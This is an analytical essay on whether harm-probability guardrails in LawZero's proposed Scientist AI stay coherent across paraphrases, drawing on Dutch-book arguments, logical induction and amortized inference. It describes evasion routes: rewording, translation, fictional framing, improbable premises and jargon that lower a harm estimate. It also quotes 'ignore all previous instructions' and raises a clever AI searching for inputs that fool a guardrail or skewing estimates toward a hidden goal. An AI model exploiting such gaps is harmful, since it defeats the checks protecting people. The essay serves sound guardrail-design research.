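# Coherence of Bayesian Harm Estimates Across Paraphrased and Logically Related Queries

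## Harm estimates as a rule for refusing, and the question of coherence

A harm estimate is the probability that a specified harmful event will follow if an AI system releases an answer or takes an action. Some AI safety proposals would use these estimates to decide what a system may do. A predictor computes the probability of harm, and a guardrail blocks the answer or action if that probability exceeds a threshold. A prominent example is Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025.

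A refusal rule based on harm estimates needs those estimates to be consistent across descriptions of the same danger. The same danger can be described in different words, languages and levels of detail, and a predictor that gives each description its own probability will block some and pass others. The rule therefore needs coherent estimates, meaning that at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. It is an open question whether a realistic predictor's harm estimates would be coherent enough to support such a rule.

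### Two ways to refuse

Today's chatbots refuse requests mainly because developers train them to. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of human text. Developers then train it further on feedback about its responses, and it learns to decline requests that resemble the ones they want it to decline. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes this kind of safety training, together with classifiers added afterwards, as the usual way of making language models safer. The training process doesn't require an estimate of how likely anyone is to be harmed. Resemblance depends partly on wording, so people have been able to get past trained refusals by rewording a request, translating it or presenting it as fiction.

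A guardrail combines a component that estimates a probability with a rule that compares the estimate to a threshold people have chosen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one AI would check another's output this way. Because a safety instruction such as "avoid harm" has many plausible interpretations, the checking system first generates a range of them. It then estimates the probability that the output violates at least one. If that probability is above the threshold, the guardrail blocks the output.

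In a toy case from LawZero, a user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives a 55% chance that this is true. Before releasing that number, the system obtains an estimate of the chance that telling the user would cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. This harm estimate is 30%, which is far too high for a deadly toxin, so the user receives only the output "noprediction". The decision to refuse depends on the harm estimate and not directly on the 55% answer to the user's question.

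The threshold can apply to the estimated probability of harm or to how much responding raises that probability compared with staying silent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the increase, so that the guardrail ignores harm that would have happened anyway. It measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where the difference between two small probabilities depends almost entirely on their ratio. The simpler 2025 rule, which limits the probability itself, is enough to show the coherence problem.

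### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio worries that AI systems which learn by imitating people and earning approval will pick up goals nobody gave them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions open to a system). They want a system with a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two.

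The system's core is the predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In one of LawZero's examples, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

The predictor should return the Bayesian posterior probability. The calculation starts with a prior, which spreads probability over many candidate explanations of how the world works and favours the short ones. Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward the explanations that predicted the data well. The probability of a new statement is the average of the probabilities that the explanations assign to it, weighted by each explanation's updated probability. No computer can do this exactly for open-ended questions about the world, so LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate the result.

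The training data also takes an unusual form, because most text records what somebody claimed, which may be false. LawZero's preprocessing step, contextualization, therefore marks "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" as an observation and leaves "the Earth is flat" as a hypothesis whose probability the network has to estimate. If flat-Earth pages filled the internet, the network would learn more about the people who write them but would have no particular reason to change its estimate of whether the Earth is flat. Guardrail designers can therefore ask the network whether releasing an answer will injure someone, rather than what a person would be likely to say about it.

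Training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. This requirement, called consequence invariance, is meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals and distorting its estimates to serve them. It does much less to prevent honest inconsistency. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the formal safety argument, states that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. If rewording a question brings its harm estimate below the refusal threshold, that would usually be deliberate misuse, an honest mistake, or both.

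### Why a probability might hold still

A harm estimate might behave more steadily across paraphrases because it is the probability of an event in the world. Whether a released answer leads to an injury does not depend on how anyone words the question, so two questions about the same event have the same right answer. A language model's native probabilities measure how likely one string of words is to follow another, and they ought to change when the words do. Bengio and colleagues made this distinction in 2025, separating the probability that a statement is true from the probability of picking particular words to express it.

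Probabilities are also easier to check against one another than refusals are. A chatbot that declines one version of a request and answers another is inconsistent too, but few logical relations connect its yes-or-no decisions. Coherent harm estimates must satisfy many such relations, which anyone can check without knowing the true risk. For example, the chance of any injury must be at least as high as the chance of a serious injury, and the chances of any injury and of no injury must add up to one.

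In the 2025 design, Bengio and colleagues want exactly one valid probability for each query and a predictor without memory between queries, so that the same query always gets the same result. A system can meet both requirements and still give different probabilities to different wordings of the same claim. In the 2026 formalism of Bengio and colleagues, each statement has its own true-or-false variable, so two wordings of one claim start out as two variables, and the network has to learn that they always have the same truth value.

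LawZero is more optimistic about deliberate attacks. It says the familiar tricks for getting round language models are "likely to lose their grip", though this needs more study. The system would treat a line such as "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, and a user could not get a more favourable estimate by adding "I believe". These are decent reasons to expect the system to resist commands and social pressure, but they don't apply to plain rewording, which involves neither. A reworded question is a different input to the neural network, which may produce a different estimate.

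In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described a network's fast predictions as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", meaning on inputs unlike the training data, and left adversarial queries outside the scope of their safety argument. They expect slower, explicit reasoning to improve coherence, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that neural networks will always make mistakes and that a clever enough AI could search for inputs on which a guardrail gives the wrong answer, as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) already do. He proposes, in part, that the predictor estimate the reliability of each answer and reject questions where reliability is low. That would help, provided the reliability estimate doesn't also change with the wording of the question.

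### Coherence and calibration

We can define coherence by listing the ways things could turn out and giving each a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. A set of probabilities is coherent if some choice of weights produces all of them. Equivalently, a set is incoherent if an opponent could put together bets that lose money for the holder of those probabilities whatever happens.

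- Paraphrase invariance requires that two queries with the same meaning receive the same probability. They are true in exactly the same possibilities, so they collect the same weight.
- The entailment rule requires that if A implies B, A receives no higher probability than B. Every possibility that makes A true makes B true as well.
- The negation rule requires that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. If a predictor gives 0.4% to "this will cause a serious injury" and 98% to "this will not cause a serious injury", the second figure implies a 2% risk and contradicts the first.

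Paraphrase invariance is the entailment rule applied in both directions, since each of two equivalent statements implies the other and neither may exceed it.

Suppose one person asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and another asks which ones to mix in order to hurt a neighbour. The same list would answer both requests, but they don't have the same meaning for estimating harm, because they are different evidence about what will happen next. A good Bayesian predictor should therefore give them different harm estimates, and doing so is coherent. Paraphrase invariance covers only changes of wording that leave the evidence the same, such as two phrasings of the designers' own question about a single exchange. Translating a request or giving it a fictional frame may or may not change the evidence, depending on whether the change reveals anything about the person asking.

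Calibration is different from coherence. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in a hundred of the events it puts at 1% occur. A predictor could be coherent but badly wrong if it gave every injury, serious or slight, a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a 999,999-in-a-million chance of not happening. A predictor can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a forecaster lives in a town where it rains on 30% of days. She always answers 30% when asked "Will it rain tomorrow?" When asked "Will there be rainfall tomorrow?", she looks at the sky and answers 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but they disagree every day. Good average accuracy on a benchmark therefore can't show that a guardrail will treat two wordings alike.

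### Three queries about one answer

Suppose a guardrail blocks any answer with a harm estimate above 1%. For one answer, the predictor receives three queries: A, a rewording of A called A', and B, which asks about a broader event.

| Query | Statement | Harm estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Releasing this answer will lead to a serious injury. | 0.4% | Release |
| A' | Somebody will suffer a serious injury because the system released this answer. | 1.5% | Block |
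| B | Releasing this answer will lead to an injury of some kind. | 0.8% | Release |

The decision flips between A and A', although the answer, the user and the danger are the same. The estimate for A' also breaks the entailment rule. Every serious injury is an injury, so A' can't be more probable than B, yet its estimate is nearly twice as high.

No distribution fits all three estimates. The possible outcomes are a serious injury, only minor injuries, and no injury. In A, the probability of a serious injury is 0.4%. In B, the probability of any injury is 0.8%, which leaves 0.4% for only minor injuries and 99.2% for no injury. These two estimates are consistent, so someone who asked only A and B would find no fault with the predictor. But in A', the probability of a serious injury is 1.5%, so the probability of only minor injuries would have to be −0.7% to reach B's total of 0.8%, which is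 impossible.

The coherence violation proves that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one, or whether the error made the guardrail too strict or too lax. If 0.4% is the right probability for a serious injury, A' should fall to 0.4%, B can stay at 0.8%, and the system should release the answer. If 1.5% is right, A should rise to 1.5%, B must rise to at least 1.5%, and the system should block the answer. All three estimates could also be wrong.

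The gap between A and A' is only 1.1 percentage points, which would matter little in an election forecast, but with a 1% threshold it determines whether the system refuses. The odds for A' are nearly four times those for A. For the worst harms, the threshold would have to be much lower than 1%. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. At such low thresholds, a fourfold difference in odds could change the decision even though the difference in percentage points would be tiny.

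### What there is to go on

A predictor that only approximates the Bayesian posterior might keep estimates like these consistent enough for a threshold to work, or it might be sensitive to wording, as trained refusals are. Testing this directly would require putting such queries to a finished Scientist AI predictor, which doesn't exist yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio and colleagues list tests of paraphrase, translation, entailment and contradiction among the checks that a concrete implementation should undergo.

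The existing evidence is therefore mostly indirect. Theorems about exact inference describe an ideal that no physical predictor reaches, and experiments on people study approximate reasoners that work very differently. Language models are the closest comparison because they are also neural networks and learn from much the same text. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing language models as guardrails in the short term, until a predictor trained from scratch could replace them. Findings about language models apply directly to that stopgap, but they are weaker evidence about the full design, which has a different training objective and differently prepared data.

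## What the probability axioms guarantee for an exact predictor

An exact predictor computes the Bayesian posterior without approximation. This ideal case helps distinguish inconsistencies caused by approximation from those that would remain even if the computation were exact. An exact predictor could not give the three estimates for A, A' and B in the example above if it treats A and A' as descriptions of the same event, but most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

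### The betting argument

The statistician Bruno de Finetti tested coherence with bets. Each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, so a probability of 0.4% means a price of 0.4 cents. An opponent may buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices, and a Dutch book is a combination of trades that guarantees the opponent a profit. By de Finetti's theorem, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) state it in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists.

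The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives one of the simplest examples of incoherent probabilities. Someone who assigns 0.51 to a sentence and 0.51 to its negation pays $1.02 for two tickets, one that pays $1 if the sentence is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses two cents.

In the three-query example, the opponent sells the predictor a ticket on A' for 1.5 cents and buys one on A for 0.4 cents. The two tickets pay out together or not at all, so the opponent keeps the 1.1-cent difference. Selling A' and buying B at 0.8 cents also guarantees a profit, which is much larger if the only injuries are minor ones.

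| What happens | Sell A', buy A | Sell A', buy B |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury | gain 1.1 cents | gain 0.7 cents |
| Only minor injuries | gain 1.1 cents | gain 100.7 cents |
| No injury | gain 1.1 cents | gain 0.7 cents |

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a single distribution produces all the prices, then each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution, so any combination of trades has an average profit of zero. A profit that averages zero can't be positive in every case, so there is no Dutch book.

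For the other half, we can treat the estimates for A, A' and B as a point in three-dimensional space. A serious injury makes all three claims true, giving the point (1, 1, 1). Minor injuries alone give (0, 0, 1), and no injury gives (0, 0, 0). The coherent estimates are the weighted averages of these points, which fill a triangle. The predictor's estimates, (0.004, 0.015, 0.008), lie off the triangle because the first two numbers differ. A plane can always separate the triangle from a point outside it, and the tilt of the plane gives the number of tickets to buy or sell on each claim.

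This gap matters even if nobody bets against a real guardrail, because a user can exploit it by trying several wordings and keeping the one with the lowest harm estimate. The user then gets a released answer rather than the opponent's 1.1 cents. The test also doesn't require knowing the true risk, which is why Andrews and Sarkar could use the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence in language models.

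### Why an exact posterior passes

Bayes' rule only redistributes the prior's weight among the possibilities. The new weights are still nonnegative and still add up to 1, which is all that coherence requires. This is true however good or bad the prior and the data are.

The negation and entailment rules therefore hold, and so does the conjunction rule, under which "A and B" can't be more probable than either part. For example, "the user follows these instructions and somebody is injured" can't be more probable than "somebody is injured", because the second is true in every possibility where the first is. The probability of "A and B" also has a lower limit, which is 70% if A has a probability of 90% and B has a probability of 80%.

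This argument assumes that each query picks out a definite set of possibilities, but people type sentences. Suppose the predictor's list of possibilities treats A, A' and B as three unrelated sentences. The list then includes all eight combinations of true and false, and any three probabilities for the sentences are coherent. The estimates 0.4%, 1.5% and 0.8% would satisfy the axioms, even though they give some probability to a case in which A' is true and A is false, which cannot happen.

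What the axioms require here depends on which version one adopts. One axiom assigns probability 1 to a class of truths, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three versions of it, covering the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), all logical truths, or all necessary truths. Propositional logic represents A and its paraphrase A' as two separate letters, so the weakest version doesn't require them to have the same probability. Requiring this for synonyms and translations takes something close to the strongest version. "Aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid" name the same compound, but no rule of logic connects the two expressions, so a predictor would have to learn the connection from data.

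For guardrails adapted from existing language models, Bengio and colleagues propose training a system to turn a sequence of words into a probability distribution over statements. That would handle ambiguity sensibly, but it would also let the harm estimate depend on wording. Suppose "serious injury" could mean one that needs hospital treatment, with a 1.5% chance, or one that causes permanent disability, with a 0.3% chance. If one phrasing makes the two readings equally likely, the averaged harm estimate is 0.9%. If another makes the hospital reading 80% likely, the estimate is 1.26%. A 1% threshold would then give different decisions for the two phrasings, even though inference about the underlying events is exact. The designers could remove this ambiguity from their own question by defining "serious injury" in advance, but they can't define everything a user might write.

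### Logical omniscience

An exact predictor must respect every equivalence and entailment, including those nobody has discovered. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so by the entailment rule an exact predictor must be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its probability must be zero. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly answer about 10%, which is incoherent in both cases.

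Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons for being unsure what a known computer program will output. A person may not know the input, which they can learn only by observation, or may not have worked out what the program does with it, which takes only reasoning. Harm estimates can involve both kinds of uncertainty. For example, whether a script will wipe a hospital's records depends on how the hospital set up its network and on what the code does. An exact predictor would give the same estimate to two scripts with identical behaviour, even if someone had thoroughly disguised one of them. No computer can do this in general, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

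The betting argument has the same requirement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookie can run a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A user who knows that a roundabout request amounts to a forbidden one is in much the same position as the bookie.

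In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, under which a reasoner's probabilities need to be coherent only over the possibilities the reasoner has not yet ruled out, some of which may be logically impossible. The rules relating the three queries therefore apply only as the reasoner learns the relations behind them. At first all eight combinations of true and false remain, and any estimates are allowed. Learning that A and A' are equivalent removes four combinations and requires A and A' to have the same probability. Learning that a serious injury is an injury removes one more, leaving the three outcomes in the table.

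That seems a fair standard for judging whether a person is being irrational. It is much less useful for a guardrail, because a predictor that had never connected A' with A would meet it, and a user who had made the connection could still get the answer by choosing the right wording. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that relaxing the entailment rule until somebody proves the implication doesn't settle what probabilities to assign while the relation is suspected but unproved.

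Checking for coherence can be hard even when all the logical relations are known. A set of 30 independent yes-or-no claims has more than a billion combinations of true and false, and the stated probabilities are coherent only if some weighting of those combinations matches all of them. The general problem is NP-complete. A correct weighting is quick to verify, since any coherent list of n probabilities has one that uses at most n + 1 combinations. Finding one is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a list of logical formulas can all be true together. Assigning every formula probability 1 turns that problem into a coherence check, because those probabilities are coherent exactly when some combination makes all the formulas true.

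Therefore, no algorithm can check coherence efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be verified quickly can also be solved quickly. This worst-case limit doesn't matter when comparing three queries about one answer, and designers could run thousands of such small checks. But they couldn't expect to certify everything a predictor might say about a complicated subject.

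### What logical induction adds

Garrabrant and colleagues respond to these limits by weakening the ban on Dutch books. They imagine a market in which every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is that day's share price, and a theorem prover gradually adds to a list of established sentences. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A trader is efficient if the computing time needed to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can be a logical inductor.

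Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) show that every price in a logical inductor converges and that the limiting prices are coherent. In one of their arguments, a trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, which is in effect a paraphrase, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. If a gap of some fixed size kept reopening, such a trader with a sensible budget could profit from it forever, so the gap must close. Another trader buys a share whenever its price is low and sells when it is high, so no price can swing back and forth indefinitely.

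A logical inductor can learn how claims are related before it learns which are true. For example, given an endless series of groups of seven claims, with exactly three true claims in each group but no easy way to tell which, it learns to give each group probabilities that add up to about 3, long before it can pick out the true claims. This suggests that a predictor could learn to give two descriptions of an answer the same harm estimate without first settling whether the answer is dangerous. The theorem applies to relations that an efficient program can list, which might include a systematic rule for rewording. But it concerns sentences in a formal language with a theorem prover, and English has no theorem prover to prove that two phrasings mean the same thing.

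The theory also gives no guarantee about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, since a finite number of bad days can cost only a finite amount of money. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay close to $1, because such a program could also decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

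Keeping losses finite is an acceptable standard for a market that runs forever, but a poor one for a guardrail against the worst harms. A wrong estimate on a single day might be enough for the guardrail to let through instructions for a nerve agent, and correcting the estimate later wouldn't retrieve them.

### Which changes may move a harm estimate

A coherent predictor should give the same estimate if the designers rephrase their question about harm with synonyms or translate it faithfully into French. Its estimate may still change if the wording of the user's own message changes, because that wording can be evidence.

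Bayes' rule updates the estimate by multiplying the odds of harm by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this wording if harm will follow divided by its probability if harm won't. If a French version of the request is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. If the user adds that the neighbour who kept her awake last night will be sorry, the ratio is well above 1 and the estimate rises. A change in the estimate is legitimate only when it matches what the wording reveals about the situation, so the form of the words alone can't justify one.

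Fiction is the most useful test of this distinction. Suppose a user asks for working instructions for making a poison and says they are for a character in a novel. The harm from releasing the text depends on whether the instructions work and whether somebody tries them. The novel doesn't change the chemistry and can only provide evidence about the person asking.

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the calculation would include the fact that the user wrote "this is for a novel," which the user might have written because it is true or to get past the guardrail.

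Mentioning a novel could lower or raise the harm estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 4% of the people who make this request intend harm, and that half of those would succeed if they got the instructions, for a harm estimate of 2%. If people with harmful intentions mention a novel half as often as everyone else, the mention lowers the estimate to about 1.02%, and a 1% threshold still blocks the answer. If they mention a novel twice as often, because they have heard that it works, the estimate rises to nearly 4%. If a fictional frame reliably lowered harm estimates, it would attract the people the guardrail is meant to stop, and an exact predictor with data on their behaviour would lower its estimate less and less in response to the frame.

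The frame can also change the answer itself. A scene in which a chemist mixes unnamed powders is useless as a recipe, so its harm estimate should be far lower. That difference is also legitimate, but it arises because the released text is different. A story that contains the full working procedure should not get a lower estimate for this reason.

### Premises with almost no probability

A fictional frame causes another problem if the query states it as a premise rather than as something the user wrote. "Given that this poison is harmless to humans, will the answer injure anyone?" asks for a conditional probability, which is the probability that the premise and the injury are both true, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, both probabilities are zero and their ratio is undefined. Bengio and colleagues note that any answer would then satisfy the predictor's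 training objective. They worry that the predictor could then give whichever answer served a hidden goal.

An exact predictor's answer is undefined only when the premise has a probability of exactly zero. An approximate predictor can give poor estimates even when that probability is merely small, because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose the premise has a probability of one in a million, and the premise and an injury together have a probability of one in 100 million, so the correct harm estimate is 1%. Overstating the joint probability by one in ten million raises the estimate to 11%, and understating it by one in 100 million lowers the estimate to zero.

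Garrabrant and colleagues give a more absurd example, in which a logical inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences. On day 17 it assigns a probability of 0.01 to the second sentence and 0.12 to both together, so the probability of the first given the second is 1,200%. Their definition caps such values at 100%, and it also assigns 100% whenever the sentence being conditioned on has probability zero. That convention is convenient for their proofs but wouldn't suit a guardrail, because "the answer will injure somebody" and "the answer will injure nobody" would both be certain given an impossible premise.

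Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose detecting impossible premises and rejecting the query. The guardrail could also reject premises whose probability falls below some small threshold, especially where harm could result, or refer the case to a human. Bengio and colleagues need a similar precaution for some of their own queries. They suggest asking what would happen if the predictor's output had no effect on the world, to stop predictions from influencing the events they describe, and warn that such a hypothetical must not contradict the training data.

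Rejecting improbable premises is a reasonable precaution, but the cut-off would be hard to set. Every added detail makes a description less probable, so an honest account of an ordinary afternoon in a laboratory, with names, times and quantities, may have a prior probability far below one in a million. A simple cut-off would reject it along with the harmless poison. The user would then get no answer, which makes the predictor less useful but not less safe. More seriously, the probability of the premise is itself an estimate, and if it changes with the wording, a user could rephrase an absurd premise until it passed.

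### Coherent and wrong

A coherent predictor can still be badly wrong, even with exact inference, if its prior leaves out the correct explanation. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the likelihood, so an explanation with no prior weight stays at zero whatever the data. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by setting no limit on the length of the theories that the prior covers. But every ten extra bits of description divide a theory's prior weight by 1,024, so the predictor may underestimate a danger that takes a long explanation until enough data arrive to offset the low prior weight.

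If the prior excludes every theory in which two common cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, the predictor would give the same low harm estimate to every wording of the question, in every language, and the guardrail would release the answer each time. A chemist could repeatedly win money betting against this predictor, but she wouldn't have a Dutch book, because she would lose her bets if the mixture turned out to be harmless.

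## What a trained approximation keeps and what it loses

An exact predictor would be coherent automatically, but LawZero plans to build an approximate one. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues require a training loss (a measure of error that training is meant to reduce) that reaches zero only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. At zero loss, two wordings that are equivalent under the posterior would get identical harm estimates. No real network will reach zero loss, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution" over its statements. How much incoherence remains depends on how the network approximates the posterior and which queries it still gets wrong.

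### Amortized inference

Amortized inference trains a network to directly output posterior probabilities or samples from the posterior. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later question takes only a quick pass through the network. Bengio and other researchers at Mila built early versions with generative flow networks. Such a network assembles an object step by step, and training adjusts its choices until it produces each object with a probability proportional to a score. If the score is the prior probability times the likelihood of the data, the network draws from the posterior without adding up the scores of all possible objects.

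Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, used this method to infer diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The network built each diagram one arrow at a time. Five variables allow 29,281 diagrams, few enough to score every one and compute the exact posterior. Across 20 test problems, the network's probabilities for particular arrows and paths correlated strongly with the exact ones.

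On a larger problem, with 5,400 measurements of proteins in immune cells, the approximation was worse. Deleu and colleagues measured how well each method's probabilities separated the arrows in a reference diagram from all other possible arrows, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the trained network 0.700, and an older sampling method, which moves between diagrams by small random changes, 0.665. The reference diagram may be incomplete, so these scores are only a rough guide to how close each approximation is to the exact posterior.

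This network lost accuracy but kept a good deal of coherence, because it computed every probability by counting features in a sample of whole diagrams. If 30 of 100 sampled diagrams contain an arrow from X to Y, at least 30 contain a path from X to Y, since an arrow is a path. The entailment rule therefore always holds within one sample, even an unrepresentative one. LawZero's predictor takes one query at a time and returns one number, and nothing in its definition ties that number to the numbers for other queries. It could be much more accurate than the diagram sampler and still rate a serious injury as more probable than an injury.

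Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied the method to text. They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden explanation, and trained a language model with six billion parameters to sample chains of reasoning in proportion to their posterior probability. In one experiment, the model did addition and subtraction with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. After training on problems with three or four numbers, it solved 95.2% of new problems with three numbers and 75.4% of those with four, but only 40.7% of those with five.

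That was still far better than ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, which reached 12.8% with five numbers. But going one step beyond the training range cut the model's accuracy almost in half. Hu and colleagues also note that their method improves a model's inference without improving its knowledge, so it doesn't address miscalibration. Both experiments are old and small, and neither tested paraphrases. They show that a network can learn to approximate a posterior well on queries like those it was trained on, but they don't establish how it behaves on unusual ones.

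### How a statement gets its meaning

LawZero's predictor has to learn which statements are equivalent. Bengio and colleagues point out that their formalism treats the theory that an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds as different from the reverse theory, although no observation could distinguish the two. Their argument that the network will learn such equivalences starts with contextualization, the step that records most text as somebody's claim.

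Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations, and proved statements count as facts. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the network must also be trained to treat "X is true" as a hidden variable and estimate its probability. This gives the network practice with factual statements in fields where almost all the data are claims. Harm is probably one of these fields, since few records directly measure whether an AI system's answer led to an injury.

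Training on contextualized data should remove one cause of sensitivity to wording. Alarmed phrases are common in news stories about accidents and dry ones in safety manuals, and a model that imitates text may pick up the associations of each. A predictor trained on contextualized data can attribute the difference to the writers without changing its estimate of the danger. However, the records don't mark which sentences mean the same thing. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualization but don't give a finished algorithm, and they expect it to make occasional errors.

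In the next step, called semantic anchoring, the network learns what a factual statement means from all the observations that the statement helps to explain, including its paraphrases, translations, consequences and contradictions. For example, if a certain mixture of cleaning products gives off chlorine, that fact explains laboratory measurements, warning labels in English and French, and reports of poisoned cleaning workers. A network that interpreted the French statement of this fact differently from the English one would need a separate explanation for the French records. This would lengthen its description of the data. Better predictions could make up for the extra length, but the misreading would usually make predictions worse.

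The argument is persuasive for statements with many records in the data. Misinterpreting a phrase that hardly appears there spoils almost no predictions, so it barely worsens the fit. An exact posterior would still tend to favor the shared meaning, because an exception takes extra bits to describe. But a trained network may not find the shortest description, so nobody can deduce from the prior alone how it will interpret a new phrase. Bengio and colleagues rely here on the way language builds new sentences from familiar parts, and on the evident ability of existing language models to interpret those sentences. These are good reasons to expect the network to interpret most rewordings correctly.

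A network can recognize that two wordings describe the same event and still give the wrong small probability for it. Suppose a serious injury follows 0.4% of the time and the predictor gives 1.5% for one wording. Under the standard logarithmic score, this error adds about 0.008 bits to the loss per case, or one bit over about 120 recorded outcomes. Predicting 80% for an event with a 50% chance puts the odds off by a similar factor but adds about 0.32 bits per case, nearly forty times as much. Compression therefore creates a strong incentive to learn that two sentences describe the same event, but a much weaker one to bring two small estimates of that event together. LawZero's design requires training to give safety queries a minimum share of the weight, which would help if that share is large enough.

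Where anchoring is weak, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to stay uncertain about the meaning and the guardrail to become more cautious as a result. This uncertainty raises the harm estimate if the predictor would otherwise have confidently read the text as harmless, but it can also lower the estimate. Suppose the harm estimate for a clearly written procedure is 5%. Given an obscure version, the predictor is only 10% sure that it describes the same procedure, and 90% sure that it describes something with a 0.1% risk. The averaged estimate is 0.59%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the clear version but releases the obscure one. Readers who know the jargon then get the procedure, even though the predictor represented its uncertainty accurately.

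### What closeness to the posterior guarantees

Suppose every estimate lies within d of the posterior. The estimates for two paraphrases with the same posterior probability can then differ by at most 2d, when one is d too high and the other d too low. If A implies B, the estimate for A can exceed the estimate for B by at most 2d, and the estimates for a claim and its denial can add up to anywhere between 1 − 2d and 1 + 2d.

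The bound can also be used in reverse to test for error without knowing the posterior. The estimates for A and A' in the earlier example differ by 1.1 percentage points, so at least one of them is 0.55 points or more from the posterior.

A guardrail can allow for a known error with a safety margin, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If d is 0.4 percentage points and the designers want to block everything with a posterior harm probability of 1% or more, they can block every estimate of 0.6% or more. Two paraphrases may still get different decisions, but only if the posterior probability is below 1%. The inconsistency makes the guardrail somewhat less useful but doesn't let through anything the designers meant to block. But if d reaches one percentage point, the same method blocks every answer.

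An error of one percentage point would be excellent in most forecasting, so the margin requires unusual precision. The worst harms require even more. If the posterior is 0.1% and d is 0.1 percentage points, one paraphrase could get 0.2% and another almost zero. LawZero's guardrail compares log-odds with and without the answer, so it needs a bound on errors in log-odds. If each of those log-odds can be off by up to d, their difference can be off by up to 2d, and two wordings of the same query can disagree by up to 4d. The accuracy argument assumes that the estimated probabilities converge, which does not by itself limit errors in log-odds when the probabilities are tiny.

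### Averaging over explanations

The estimates so far could all come from a single fast pass through the network. LawZero's design adds a slower mode with a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the query. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and how likely the harm would be if the statement were true and if it were false. The system then averages the two harm estimates, weighting each by the probability of its case. For example, the Explainer might propose "the procedure in this answer works". Suppose the predictor assigns that statement a probability of 20%, and estimates the chance of a serious injury at 3% if the procedure works and 0.5% if it doesn't. The harm estimate is then 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%.

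Averaging could bring paraphrases closer together because they can share an explanation. The probability that the procedure works doesn't depend on how the question about injury is worded, so A and A' could both use the same 20%. But the wording still affects the 3% and the 0.5%, and it can also affect the choice of statements, since the Explainer receives the query. If all the predictor's probabilities were exact, any choice of statements would give the same average. With approximate probabilities, different choices can give different harm estimates. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. Every probability in the average comes from the same predictor.

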